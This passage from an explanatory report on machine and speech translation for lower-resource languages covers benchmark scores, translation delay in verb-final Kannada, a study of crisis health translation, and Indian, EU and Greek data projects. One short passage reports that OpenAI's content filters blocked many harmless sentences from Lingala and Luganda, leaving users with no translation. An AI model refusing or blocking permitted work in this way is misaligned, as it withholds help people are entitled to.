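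| Language family | Includes | From text | From speech | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indo-European | Greek, Ukrainian | 65.2 | 59.1 | 6.1 |
| Dravidian | Kannada | 62.1 | 58.0 | 4.1 |
| Afro-Asiatic | Arabic, Hausa | 62.7 | 49.4 | 13.3 |
| Atlantic-Congo | Yoruba, Igbo | 51.0 | 33.2 | 17.8 |
| Nilotic | Luo | 39.9 | 22.6 | 17.3 |

The Atlantic-Congo languages are 11 points behind the Dravidian ones in text translation and 25 points behind in speech translation. Yoruba and Igbo speakers therefore lose more accuracy than Kannada speakers when they speak to a translation system instead of typing, and many of those who cannot read have no alternative to speech.

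Part of the problem is that Gemini often misidentifies some spoken languages. It identified Nilotic languages correctly 99% of the time in writing but only 50% of the time in speech. For Dravidian languages, it was right almost every time in both. A live translator that detects the language automatically could therefore mistake Luo, a Nilotic language, for another language before transcription begins.

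Accuracy also depended heavily on which company made the recogniser. In South Asian languages such as Kannada, Gemini got 7.7% of characters wrong and OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio got 35.1% wrong. The two were much closer in eastern European languages such as Ukrainian, at 9.9% and 12.0%.

In translating speech into English, Gemini averaged 58.3 for South Asia, 58.3 for western, northern and southern Europe, 62.2 for eastern Europe and 37.6 for Africa. These averages suggest that Kannada, Greek and Ukrainian are all well served, at least when their speakers are translated for an English listener.

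Ukrainian would probably score about the same as Greek (21.1) and Spanish (22.8) in Du and colleagues' test, because the Whisper and NLLB cascade scored between 19.6 and 23.7 on all seven Slavic languages they included. Kannada's score is harder to predict. The cascade's 12.9 for Tamil suggests that Kannada could also score low, but it might not do as badly, because a Meta recogniser made fewer errors on Kannada Bible recordings than on Tamil ones.

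### Nigerian languages and accents

*NaijaS2ST* (Maltais, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested speech translation between English and four Nigerian languages: Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. By the paper's count, each has between 34 and 121 million speakers. To make the recordings, the team paid 284 people $15 per 250 sentences to read aloud, mostly from the news, into the messaging app Telegram. The English readers came from both northern and southern Nigeria, since most English test sets contain few African accents. After quality checks, 269 hours of recordings remained.

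Bilingual raters scored 100 translated sentences per direction on a scale from 0 to 100, considering the meaning and pronunciation of the spoken output. The cascade consisted of Omnilingual ASR, NLLB and a synthetic voice from Gemini 2.5. In the "Gemini 3.1" row, Gemini 3.1 translated the audio directly into text, which the Gemini 2.5 voice read aloud.

| System | Hausa to English | Igbo to English | Yoruba to English | English to Hausa | English to Igbo | English to Yoruba |
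|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 75.0 | 47.5 | 74.7 | 82.1 | 73.9 | 76.0 |
| SeamlessM4T (direct) | 4.1 | 29.0 | 59.3 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 | 99.2 | 72.8 | 93.2 | 88.5 | 83.4 | 94.0 |

The cascade and Gemini 3.1 used the same synthetic voice, so the gap between them must come mainly from recognition and translation. The gap is widest for Igbo speech, which was also the hardest for both systems. SeamlessM4T's 4.1 for Hausa is not a fair measure of direct translation, because the model does not support Hausa, so the researchers had to label it as Arabic.

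Gemini's scores for Hausa and Yoruba are remarkable for languages that older models handled badly. However, the team replaced every test recording that had background noise or came from a poor microphone, so the scores apply to clear recordings of people reading news sentences. Gemini also had a few worked examples to follow.

Direct translation did better than the cascade at translating speech into text. After training on the new recordings, SeamlessM4T scored 52.4 from Igbo on a version of COMET made for African languages, against 42.9 for the cascade. From Yoruba, the scores were 60.3 and 50.6. Gemini 3.1 scored higher than both, with 56.2 from Igbo and 65.9 from Yoruba. So cascades do not have the advantage in Igbo and Yoruba that they have in the larger languages, even with a recogniser built for small languages.

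The study also found that COMET scores can be too high when text is left untranslated. Before the extra training, SeamlessM4T scored 55.4 on COMET from English into Yoruba, although much of its output was still in English. The failure was clear from its chrF++ score, which was only 14.2.

Maltais and colleagues also compared British and Nigerian accents for the synthetic English voice. The accent made little difference to the scores, except that the cascade did worse on Pidgin with the British accent. The comparison used a recogniser's transcripts of the speech, so it does not show which accent Nigerian listeners find easier to follow.

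Gemini's translations were sometimes more than twice as long as the human ones. The researchers read the 50 longest and found that all were accurate but wordy paraphrases. The extra length is harmless in text, but a sentence twice as long takes about twice as long to read aloud, so in a live conversation the spoken translation would fall behind the speaker. The researchers did not test delay, but they caution that models like Gemini may be slower than the alternatives.

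### Measuring delay

Two common measures of a live translator's delay are starting offset, the time before the translation begins, and average lagging, how far the translation trails the speaker over the whole sentence. According to *Findings of the IWSLT 2024 Evaluation Campaign* (2024), systems that produced text could lag by up to two seconds on average, and systems that produced speech had to start within 2.5 seconds.

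Average lagging compares a real system with an ideal one that keeps perfect pace with the speaker. In its simplest form, it counts words instead of seconds. For the *i*-th word of the translation,

lag = (source words heard so far) − (i − 1) × (source length ÷ translation length).

The measure averages these lags up to and including the first word produced after the speaker finishes. The difference between the two measures matters most for languages like Kannada.

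### One Kannada sentence, word by word

Suppose the colleague who is not coming tomorrow gives more detail: *nānu nāḷe beḷigge nimma kachērige baruvudilla* ("I will not come to your office tomorrow morning"). The table shows how much of the English a careful system could speak after hearing each word.

| Kannada word | Meaning | English it can now speak |
|---|---|---|
| *nānu* | I | "I" |
| *nāḷe* | tomorrow | – |
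| *beḷigge* | in the morning | – |
| *nimma* | your | – |
| *kachērige* | to office | – |
| *baruvudilla* | come-not | "will not come to your office tomorrow morning" |

As in the shorter sentence, the translation can't continue past "I" until the speaker reaches the last word. The first two syllables of that word aren't enough, because *baruttēne*, "I will come", begins with the same two. If the speaker says two words a second, the listener hears "I" after half a second and then nothing for another two and a half seconds.

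The Ukrainian version is *ya ne pryidu zavtra vrantsi do vashoho ofisu*, "I not will-come tomorrow morning to your office". The verb is the third word, so the system can say "I will not come" after a second and a half and then follow the speaker almost word for word. Greek usually leaves out "I", so the system has to wait for the verb ending to show who is coming, but the verb is again the third word (*den tha értho*, "not will I-come").

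The starting offset is the same for Kannada and Ukrainian, since "I" can come out after one word in both, but their average lagging differs. For Kannada, the lag is 1 word at "I" and 6 − 1 × 6/9 ≈ 5.3 words at "will", an average of 3.2. For Ukrainian, the average over the nine English words is 0.9. A company's figure for the time before its translation starts would therefore not reflect this difference.

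A system can shorten the silence by changing the English word order, as in "Tomorrow morning, at your office, I won't be there". Human interpreters do this too, but longer sentences soon become awkward. The other option is to guess the verb before the speaker says it.

### Waiting or guessing

*Overcoming Latency Bottlenecks in On-Device Speech Translation* (Ahmed, Seide and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of rule for deciding when to translate. Under a fixed rule called wait-k, a system waits for *k* words and then produces one word for each new word it hears. With *k* set to 3, it would say "I" after *beḷigge* and "will" after *nimma*. After *kachērige* it would have to choose between "not" and "come" without having heard the verb, and would probably choose "come", which would be wrong. A larger *k* would avoid the mistake but would needlessly delay translation from Spanish.

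An adaptive rule determines after each word whether to translate or wait for more speech. Ahmed and colleagues trained their system to do this using an ordinary translation model that processes whole sentences. For each word of its translation, that model assigns weights showing how much it relies on each source word. The live system learns to produce a word once it has received source words that carry enough of the total weight, including the one with the largest share. In the Kannada example, "not" would depend mostly on *baruvudilla*, so the system would wait for that word. "Tomorrow" would also have to wait, even though the speaker said it second, because it comes after "not" in the English.

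Like Microsoft's service, their system shows early guesses on the screen but speaks only settled text, because a wrong caption can be replaced without much harm, while a spoken mistake has to be corrected aloud. The researchers tested the system only between English and Spanish, French or Italian, which they chose because the word order gives many chances to translate early. The results therefore don't show how it would handle Kannada.

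Japanese, which also puts the verb last, gives a better idea of the delay involved. *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2026) measured delay and quality together for two systems translating from English. Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 lagged by 5.3 seconds into Chinese, 7.9 into German and 9.4 into Japanese. The other system, SeamlessStreaming, lagged by only 2.4 seconds into Japanese and scored 42.9 for quality. Seed scored 45.5, less than three points higher, with seven seconds more delay. Translation into Kannada probably has a similar problem, since the system has to hold back the verb until the English speaker has mentioned the place and the time.

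Newer systems can translate with short delays when the languages are suitable. *SimPOTrans* (2026) reports a COMET score of 0.87 (87 on the scale used above) from English into German, with an average lag of 1.6 seconds. A Japanese interpreting system for 15 languages, described in *Language-free Experience at Expo 2025 Osaka* (2026), splits speech into chunks and translates them in order, because quality falls if translation starts before the system has received enough speech.

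Few, if any, measurements cover both delay and accuracy for small languages. IWSLT's live track in 2024 covered English into German, Chinese and Japanese, and Czech into English. One 2026 entry, described in *A Pocket Offline Model for Simultaneous Speech Translation as CUNI Submission*, used a model that supports 25 languages but competed only from Czech into English and from English into German and Italian. IWSLT has a separate low-resource track, whose ten language pairs in 2026 included Quechua to Spanish, according to its *low resource* page.

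The larger comparisons do not fill the gap, because Du and colleagues, Beyene and colleagues, and Maltais and colleagues all tested finished recordings, and Geleta and colleagues scripted a longer delay for Kannada instead of measuring it. Ahmed and colleagues assume that a live translator can do no better than one that sees the whole sentence. If so, the Whisper and NLLB cascade's score of 8.0 for Bengali is roughly the highest it could reach in live translation, even when the speaker reads prepared sentences into a good microphone.

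## A test of commercial translation for pandemics, 2023 to 2026

Scores on FLORES or FLEURS rank systems and languages, but they don't show whether a translation is good enough to act on. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tried to judge this for health information in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* They tested seven commercial systems on written sentences about Covid-19 in 36 languages and set minimum scores for a usable translation. Aid organisations had marked 19 of the languages as priorities. For 17 of those 19, no system met the minimum when translating from English.

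### Where the sentences and languages came from

The sentences come from TICO-19, a test set that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Facebook, two universities and the charity Translators without Borders, among others, began building in March 2020. It has 3,071 English sentences (Anastasopoulos, Cattelan and colleagues, 2020, *TICO-19*). Most come from Wikipedia and medical papers, and the rest include news, travel advice and official announcements. There are also 141 short phrases from medical conversations, such as "are you having any shortness of breath?" Developers used the collection containing these phrases to build Haitian Creole translation systems after the 2010 earthquake.

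Professional translators put the same sentences into every language, in three groups:

- The nine pivot languages, such as Arabic, French, Hindi and Swahili, are shared languages across large regions. Some translators worked from one of these instead of English, for example from French into Congolese Swahili.
- The priority languages are those for which Translators without Borders had many requests, or which its partners, such as the Red Cross, needed. They include Amharic, Dinka, Hausa, Khmer, Lingala, Pashto, Somali, Tigrinya and Zulu.
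- The eight important languages, such as Bengali, Burmese, Tagalog and Tamil, have millions of speakers in South and South-East Asia.

The languages are grouped by need rather than by available data, but most of the priority languages are among those with the least data. In 2020, Anastasopoulos and colleagues found no ready-made translation system or public training text for Pashto, Tigrinya or Dinka. A free system scored 48.7 BLEU translating from English into Spanish and 3.0 into Luganda.

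Good reference translations were also hard to get. The Somali, Amharic and Khmer translations needed several rounds, often because translators without medical knowledge had misunderstood the English. For Dinka, the project had to skip editing, so some of the low Dinka scores may come from faults in the human translation.

Bansal and colleagues used the 2,100 sentences in TICO-19's test set. Their 36 languages include Eritrean and Ethiopian Tigrinya, counted separately, but not Greek, Kannada or Ukrainian.

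The researchers tested Google Translate and Microsoft Translator in 2023, 2025 and 2026. In 2026 they also tested five language models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o was old by then, and the last three are small and cheap. GPT-5.4 was the only recent full-size model, and the researchers turned off its reasoning to save time and money.

### What counts as usable

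Bansal and colleagues classify a system as usable for a language if it scores above 30 on BLEU and above 45 on chrF++, which both measure overlap with a human translation. They classify it as borderline if it passes only one threshold.

The 30 comes from a table in Google Cloud's *Evaluating models*, which describes scores of 30 to 40 as "understandable to good translations". The 45 comes from Costa-jussà and colleagues, who used it for a different purpose, detecting insults that a model had added.

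Google's translations from English into Amharic scored 12.5 on BLEU and 35.8 on chrF++, failing both tests. Its translations from Amharic into English scored 38.2 and 61.0, passing both. By this rule, an English-speaking aid worker could use Google to read an Amharic report of an outbreak but not to reply in Amharic. Google's translations from English into Zulu were borderline, scoring 20.3 on BLEU and 53.6 on chrF++.

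Bansal and colleagues checked the rule by having four people compare machine translations into English with the original English sentences. The raters saw seven sets of output from Microsoft and Gemini, covering Hindi, Lingala, Eritrean Tigrinya and Dinka. They scored each sentence from 1 to 5, where 3 meant that the necessary information would get through but might need checking.

The average was 1.8 for Dinka, about 3.6 for Lingala with both systems, and 4.5 and 4.8 for Hindi. A straight line fitted to the seven averages reached 3 at a BLEU score of 23.5 and a chrF++ score of 45.1. This supports the chrF++ threshold and suggests the BLEU threshold is too strict. But there are only seven averages, all for translation into English, and most of the failures are in translation from English.

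A system with an acceptable average can still produce dangerous translations. Microsoft's translations from Lingala pass the rule, but the raters found a critical error, such as a misleading or incomprehensible translation, in 7.1% of them. If such errors occur at random, a ten-sentence message has about a 52% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.929¹⁰).

### Nearly complete coverage, uneven quality

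When TICO-19 began, more than half of its languages had no commercial translation system. By 2026, all 36 languages in the test had at least one. GPT-5.4-mini accepted every language in both directions, and Google's developer service lacked only translation into Dari.

For the language models, though, coverage only meant that the model usually produced some text in the right language. GPT-5.4-mini counted as covering Dinka, but it translated a sentence about screening patients with fever as "People are lazy, foolish, and full of anger and hatred". Claude refused to translate 62% of the Dinka sentences into English, usually with a message that it did not know the language well enough. A refusal is much safer than a fluent but made-up translation for a health worker who can't read Dinka.

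The table applies the rule to the best system for each language, using the scores in the paper's appendix.

| Group | Languages | Out of English: usable | borderline | unusable | Into English: usable | borderline | unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivot | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Important | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Priority | 19 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

Public health instructions mostly have to be translated from English, and the priority languages do worst in that direction. Only Khmer and Lingala pass, and there are doubts about both.

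Khmer is written without spaces between words, so Bansal and colleagues had to count matching characters instead of words, which they acknowledge inflates the score. Google's score into Khmer, 67.2 BLEU, would count as "often better than human" in Google's own table. That is hard to believe when its score into French is 34.9. The same problem affects Burmese, one of the three important languages that pass.

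Lingala passes only with Microsoft, which scored 44.2 on BLEU, while no other system scored above 15.9. Microsoft also scored 13 chrF++ points higher translating into Lingala than out of it, the reverse of the usual pattern. Training on the public TICO-19 translations or very similar text could produce such a result, as could a good private collection of Lingala text. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

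Bansal and colleagues raise the same suspicion about Spanish, because several systems did far better on medical papers and encyclopedia articles than on the conversational phrases. Google scored 59.0 BLEU on the papers and 38.8 on the phrases, for example. This evidence is weak because the free system that Anastasopoulos and colleagues tested in 2020, when the Spanish translations were new, already showed a similar gap, scoring 49.9 on the papers and 32.1 on the phrases.

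### Is the gap between directions real?

Google's chrF++ scores for Spanish are almost the same in both directions, at 74.2 from English and 74.7 into English. For Amharic, the scores are 35.8 from English and 61.0 into English. Some of that 25-point gap must come from the scoring. Amharic script writes a consonant and its vowel as one character, so one wrong vowel makes a larger share of the word's characters wrong than it would in English.

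The BLEU threshold of 30 comes from a Google Cloud table. On the same page, Google Cloud strongly discourages comparing BLEU scores across languages, but using a single threshold for 36 languages requires that comparison.

COMET, the trained metric, shows almost no gap for Amharic. On a scale of 0 to 100, Google scored 86.6 translating out of English and 87.8 translating into it. Bansal and colleagues left COMET out of their rule because it does not support many of the priority languages and can be unreliable even for those it does support.

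Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SSA-COMET*, agree that standard trained metrics work poorly for African languages, but add that BLEU and chrF also match human judgments poorly. They collected more than 63,000 human ratings of translations into 13 African languages and trained a new version of COMET on these ratings. Five of the languages are on the TICO-19 priority list: Amharic, Hausa, Kinyarwanda, Lingala and Zulu.

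*AfriScience-MT* (Abdulmumin, Gwadabe and colleagues, 2026) used this metric to test three of the same models on science texts, mostly plain-language summaries. With ten example translations in the prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 66.6 into Amharic and 69.7 out of it. Without examples, it scored 61.7 and 69.1. The gap between the two directions is therefore much smaller than under chrF++, but it doesn't disappear. The comparison is still imperfect, because Li and colleagues' raters judged only translations into African languages, and the metric may be less accurate for English output.

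Amharic may therefore be closer to usable than the rule implies, and so may Tigrinya, which shares its script. This is unlikely for Dinka, because translations from Dinka into English were also poor, and the script of the output can't explain that.

In translation out of English, all eight borderline priority languages pass on chrF++ but fail on BLEU. If chrF++ were the only measure, ten of the 19 priority languages would be usable instead of two. Lowering the BLEU threshold to 23.5, the value from the human check, would add only Hausa and Pashto, with Nepali missing by 0.04. In translation into English, the lower threshold would make every priority language usable except Dinka.

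A major conference rejected an earlier version of Bansal and colleagues' paper, largely because it relied on BLEU. They reply that crisis managers, some of whom already use these tools, have almost nothing else to guide them. That is a fair reason to publish the scores, but it does not show that 30 is the right threshold for Zulu. Human ratings of translations out of English would be the most useful next step.

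### Dedicated translators and language models

Google scored highest for most languages in both directions, and Bansal and colleagues conclude that language models could not compete with dedicated translators for the priority languages. This is true for most translation out of English. Into Pashto, for example, Google scored 48.5 on chrF++ and the best language model scored 42.7. Kinyarwanda is one exception, with GPT-5.4 scoring 49.1 and Google 47.9.

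The conclusion is too strong for translation into English. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced usable translations from 13 of the 19 priority languages, one more than either Google or Microsoft. It also had the best scores for Oromo, Eritrean Tigrinya and Sorani, a Kurdish language written in Arabic script.

OpenAI's content filters also blocked many harmless sentences when the GPT models were translating, including about 27% of those from Lingala and 18% of those from Luganda. It isn't clear whether the filters misread the original or the model produced something offensive. Bansal and colleagues scored blocked sentences as blank, since the user gets no translation. When they left these sentences out, GPT-5.4's scores for translation from Luganda rose from 28.5 BLEU and 48.0 chrF++ to 34.7 and 56.8, enough to change its rating from borderline to usable.

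Models also sometimes wrote the wrong language. When asked for Kurmanji, the Kurdish language written in Latin letters in TICO-19, GPT-5.4 and Gemini wrote Sorani instead. The cheaper GPT-5.4-mini correctly wrote Kurmanji.

These results probably understate what language models can do, because the researchers used one short prompt with no examples. Abdulmumin and colleagues found that a different prompt with ten examples raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average score from 57.0 to 68.0, and GPT-5.4's from 65.0 to 68.3. Newer models, such as the Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite that Du and colleagues tested on speech, may also do better. But an aid worker using a chatbot during an outbreak is unlikely to have ten good Luganda translations to include in the prompt.

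### Three years of changes

The sentences stayed the same and the researchers recalculated all scores with the same software, so differences between years reflect changes in the services. The table shows chrF++ scores.

| Service | Direction | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Amharic to English | 59.6 | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Google | English to Amharic | 33.9 | 33.8 | 35.8 |
| Google | Somali to English | 57.5 | 37.1 | 59.4 |
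| Google | Kurmanji to English | – | 47.1 | 63.6 |
| Microsoft | English to Lingala | 59.0 | 58.2 | 65.6 |
| Microsoft | English to Pashto | 46.6 | 37.8 | 39.5 |
| Microsoft | English to Somali | 53.0 | 53.0 | 44.9 |

Most scores for the priority languages, including Google's for Amharic, changed only slightly. But Google's Somali-to-English service went from usable in 2023 to unusable in 2025 and back to usable in 2026. The cause is unknown. The service was tested only once in each of those years, so the fault could have lasted a day or a year. A health agency that had checked the service in 2023 would have had no reason to expect the fault.

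Microsoft's translations into Pashto and Somali fell from borderline to unusable. Google's were borderline for both languages in 2026, so a user could have switched, but only after noticing the decline, which is difficult for someone who can't read the language. An organisation that depends on one of these services would have to test it regularly, using sentences whose correct translations it already has.

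### What this means for Africa

Bansal and colleagues argue that the gaps matter most in Africa. They cite *Natural disasters* (2024), a study of 11,360 disasters between 1995 and 2022. They report that biological disasters, mainly epidemics, made up 32.2% of disasters in Africa, compared with 5.6% in Asia, 4.6% in the Americas and 2.9% in Europe.

The figures imply that roughly 60 to 70% of all the biological disasters were in Africa, since the worldwide share was 10.6% and Asia had 4,390 of the disasters. Africa's high share therefore doesn't seem to result simply from having fewer floods and earthquakes. This is good evidence about where outbreaks happen, but weaker evidence about the next pandemic, which by definition would spread across much of the world.

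Arabic, Swahili and Lingala are the only African languages in the test with usable translation in both directions. The paper reports that about half of the African languages have usable translation into English, or close to 80% counting borderline cases. Its 2026 tables show more, with 10 of 15 usable, or 14 of 15 counting borderline cases. The lower figures match the 2025 scores, so the researchers probably did not update them.

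For the languages that fail the test, Bansal and colleagues suggest that responders may have to use a regional or colonial language, such as Swahili or French. They acknowledge that this leaves out people who don't speak it, even where it is an official language. The test also covers only translation to and from English, while Médecins Sans Frontières, for example, works mainly in other languages. A French-speaking clinic in Kinshasa needs translation from French to Lingala, and Microsoft's high score from English does not show how well it translates from French.

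Greek, Kannada and Ukrainian would probably pass in translation into English, as every pivot and important language did. From English, Ukrainian would probably pass because Russian did, scoring 35.5 on BLEU and 59.6 on chrF++. Greek is also likely to pass, because its scores in other tests are close to those of Arabic, which passed. Kannada would more likely be borderline, like Tamil, Marathi, Bengali and Urdu. These estimates apply only to written text, because TICO-19 does not test speech recognition.

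## Public projects to build data for Kannada, Greek and Ukrainian

The Indian government has paid people to record and translate Kannada to create data for machine translation. European Union institutions have translated their laws and debates into Greek since 1981, and developers train translation systems on these texts. A fair amount of Ukrainian translation data already existed when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in February 2022, and universities abroad then built translation systems for the language to help refugees.

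### Kannada text

India's main public programme is Bhashini, which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology launched in 2022. It offers translation and speech technology for the 22 scheduled languages listed in the constitution. AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, has built some of the largest datasets for these languages, partly with funding from Bhashini.

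To train *IndicTrans2*, AI4Bharat assembled 230 million sentence pairs between English and the 22 languages. Kannada has about 23.6 million of them and Hindi 39.3 million. The 2021 training set in which Kannada was far behind Icelandic had only 14,303 Kannada pairs.

People translated only about 134,000 of the Kannada pairs, or 0.6%. Nearly all the rest came from mining the web and other documents. Santali had no mined pairs, because there was hardly any text to mine and no suitable model to mine it with. Translators produced all 24,300 of its pairs, and Kannada has almost a thousand times as many in total.

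AI4Bharat also commissioned a test set of 2,527 English sentences, more than half of them from everyday conversations, with translations into all 22 languages. To catch translators who copied machine translations, it compared each batch with the output of several translation systems. If a batch was more than 10 BLEU points closer to one system's output than to the others, a different translator retranslated it.

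The resulting model has lasted well. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat (2026), in *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs*, compared translators on FLORES sentences from English. These are some of the chrF++ scores:

| System | Parameters | Kannada | Hindi | Santali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndicTrans2 (2023) | 1 billion | 54.6 | 58.1 | 27.8 |
| Sarvam-Translate | 4 billion | 52.9 | 57.3 | 32.0 |
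| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 50.1 | 55.5 | 21.6 |
| TranslateGemma | 27 billion | 46.9 | 51.7 | 16.4 |

A three-year-old public model scores higher in Kannada than general models about 30 times its size. But the test covers only single sentences, and chrF++ can undervalue a good paraphrase, so the larger models may translate better than their scores suggest.

NVIDIA and AI4Bharat used Gemma 4 to translate whole English documents into Kannada and 11 other languages, as part of a 2.8-trillion-token collection for training Indian language models. In an early sample, automatic checks flagged 30% of the Kannada documents for containing another script, compared with 0.4% of the Hindi ones. Some of the flagged text was probably legitimate, such as foreign names, but a later review found stray Korean words in Kannada translations. The team then had the model rewrite poor translations, but did not measure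 how many of these errors remained.

### Recording speech across India

Collecting speech data required far more fieldwork. AI4Bharat recorded 7,348 hours of speech from 16,237 people in 145 districts for *IndicVoices* (Javed, Nawale and colleagues, 2024). The project employed 1,893 people, including about 700 transcribers.

Local organisers looked for participants to fill quotas of at least 15% from each of four age groups and each of four levels of education, including no schooling. A coordinator explained the purpose and the pay, and the participant signed a consent form. Participants then used their own phones to answer questions, give commands to an imaginary voice assistant and, if they could read, read sentences aloud. They also acted out conversations with one another over an ordinary telephone line, since many poorer users have no smartphone.

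Each session took one to four hours and had to produce at least 20 minutes of recordings. Participants received half a day's wages at the local rate.

AI4Bharat found it harder to recruit participants than it had expected. *IndicVoices* (2025), its account of the fieldwork, reports that many people feared fraud, especially when the tasks mentioned digital payments. Questions written for city dwellers also failed in villages, so the team replaced "hailing a cab" with arranging transport for cattle or grain.

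Some participants gave a false age or gender, and some recorded under several identities. The team began asking for a short video. Female staff compared it with the registration details and the recordings, then deleted it. Women who did not want to appear on video could make a live call to a female staff member instead.

Transcription was slower than recording, and the team had transcribed only 1,639 of the 7,348 hours when Javed and colleagues published their paper. People often pronounce the Hindi word *mujhe* ("to me") as *muje*, and transcribers disagreed about which to write. The project decided to produce two transcripts, one of what the person said and one in standard spelling, and to check them in two rounds.

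The collection has since grown to about 23,700 hours from 51,000 speakers, according to *VAANI* (Pulikodan, Singh and colleagues, 2026). *IndicVoices-R* (2024) describes a cleaned-up version for building synthetic voices, with 9 to 175 hours per language.

VAANI is a separate project run by Google and the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Its organisers selected participants by district instead of by language. They showed each participant pictures and asked them to say whatever came to mind in the language they spoke at home. Using pictures works for people who cannot read and for languages that have no writing system. The project has recorded 31,255 hours of speech in 105 languages from 158,441 people in 165 districts, but has transcribed only 2,043 hours.

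### Kannada speech recognition compared with Hindi

Javed and colleagues trained a speech recogniser called IndicASR on their own recordings, including 50 hours of Kannada and 65 of Hindi. The table shows word error rates on other recordings from the same project.

| Recogniser | Kannada | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| IndicASR | 30.3% | 15.0% |
| Google USM | 46.5% | 20.5% |
| Microsoft Azure | 57.3% | 27.2% |
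| OpenAI Whisper | 96.5% | 34.0% |

IndicASR made about a third fewer errors in Kannada than Google's model, the best of the other models tested. Training on similar recordings gave IndicASR an advantage, but the other models also performed badly on spontaneous Kannada speech recorded on ordinary phones.

By 2026, developers had far more Kannada speech data. Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues (2026) combined 24 public datasets in *SraVaani 1.0* and obtained 2,142 hours of transcribed Kannada and 3,615 hours of Hindi. Much of the Kannada probably came from RESPIN, which Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2025) describe in *RESPIN-S1.0* as more than 10,000 hours of people reading aloud in the dialects of nine languages, including Kannada.

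Even so, the best of four recent speech recognisers still got 27.4% of words wrong in Kannada, averaged over five test sets. The best result for Hindi was 13.8%, averaged over eight test sets. These figures can't be compared with the 2024 ones because the recordings differ. Some of the gap between the languages comes from the scoring, which penalises Kannada's long words. The rest probably reflects a real difference in accuracy, which would mean that more hours of the same kind of speech won't be enough for Kannada.

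Tulu, a relative of Kannada spoken on the coast of Karnataka, is much worse off. It is not a scheduled language, and none of the three rival systems officially supports it. SraVaani, the model trained on the combined datasets, got 57.3% of Tulu words wrong, and the rivals each got at least 75% wrong. The test contained only about seven minutes of speech, so the exact figures are unreliable, but all four systems clearly did badly.

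### Bhashini in use

Indian public bodies have announced many uses for Bhashini, though not all of these services are necessarily running. *Multilingual Access Boost in Public Procurement via BHASHINI* (IANS, 2026) reported a June agreement to offer the government's purchasing marketplace in 22 languages. In October, a Karnataka minister said the state would use Bhashini for citizen services (webindia123, *Karnataka to leverage Bhashini AI to deliver citizen services in local languages*, 2026).

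Other uses of Bhashini are further along. It provided live translation at a course for foreign civil servants in October, according to Odisha Diary's *Bhashini's Voice Beyond Borders* (2026). Prokerala's *Govt launches AI-enabled document translation solution* (2026) reports that India's national auditor has a version for translating official documents, with people overseeing the work.

Prokerala's *BHASHINI showcases multilingual AI healthcare solutions* (2026) describes how doctors at JIPMER, a large public hospital in Puducherry, can dictate case histories and discharge instructions through a link between Bhashini and the hospital's records system. The ministry also demonstrated Bhashini's use at AIIMS, another public hospital, for conversations between doctors and patients who speak different languages.

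None of these announcements gives an error rate, and good results on FLORES sentences or paid recordings do not show how the service performs on a hospital ward. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025) tested other speech recognisers on clinical speech. The lowest word error rates were 35.0% in Kannada, 18.5% in Hindi and 14.2% in English, all from Google's Gemini. Whisper's word error rate in Kannada was 98.6%. Bhashini may do better or worse, but these results are a good reason to test it on Kannada-speaking patients before relying on it.

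### Greek and the EU's translators

Greek became an official language of the European Communities, the forerunner of the EU, when Greece joined in 1981. European law has to appear in every official language, so the institutions' professional translators produce parallel text as part of their ordinary work, without the need for volunteers or a separate collection project.

The European Parliament's debates alone have supplied about 1.2 million Greek–English sentence pairs, more than the million at which translation quality tends to improve. The European Commission also publishes its translators' past work for reuse. Because the same documents exist in all the EU's official languages, developers can extract Greek–Finnish or Greek–Portuguese pairs without going through English.

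The Commission trained its own translation service, eTranslation, largely on this material. Public administrations across the EU can use it for free, so a Greek ministry can translate a document without a contract with Google or DeepL. But the training text is mostly legal and political, and it contains very little of the Greek a patient would use to tell a doctor "my chest hurts when I climb the stairs".

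The EU's Greek data is nearly all writing or edited transcripts of speech. Irish, Maltese and Estonian are also official EU languages, yet DeepL has no synthetic voice for them. EU membership has therefore helped Greek text translation much more than Greek speech translation.

The Institute for Language and Speech Processing, a public research institute in Athens, released Meltemi, an open Greek language model, in 2024 and a stronger one, Krikri, in 2025. It took existing models from the companies Mistral and Meta and continued training them on Greek, using about 57 billion Greek tokens for Krikri. It also added Greek words and word pieces to the tokeniser.

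For speech, its researchers collected about 800 hours of Greek podcasts and transcribed them with Whisper. This costs far less than paying people to transcribe, and podcasts are closer to conversation than parliamentary debates are. But a recogniser trained on these transcripts can learn Whisper's mistakes, and the method works only because Whisper was already fairly good at Greek.

### Cypriot Greek

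Little of this help reaches a dialect like Cypriot Greek. Several hundred thousand people speak it at home, but schools, courts and newspapers in Cyprus mainly use Standard Greek, and so do the EU's translators. Cypriot has no generally accepted spelling, and people often write it in Latin letters in text messages.

Differences between Standard and Cypriot Greek can change the meaning of a translation. "I will not come" is *den tha értho* in Standard Greek and *en tha érto* in Cypriot. A recogniser trained on speech from Athens could miss the short *en* and write *tha értho*, "I will come". The translation system would then produce fluent English with the opposite meaning.

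Researchers at the University of Crete have collected written samples of Cypriot and three other Greek dialects. These samples can help a program recognise that a text is Cypriot, but a speech translator also needs transcribed Cypriot recordings. Products that list "Greek" have normally been tested only on the standard language, so Cypriot speakers cannot assume these products will work for them.

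### Ukrainian after February 2022

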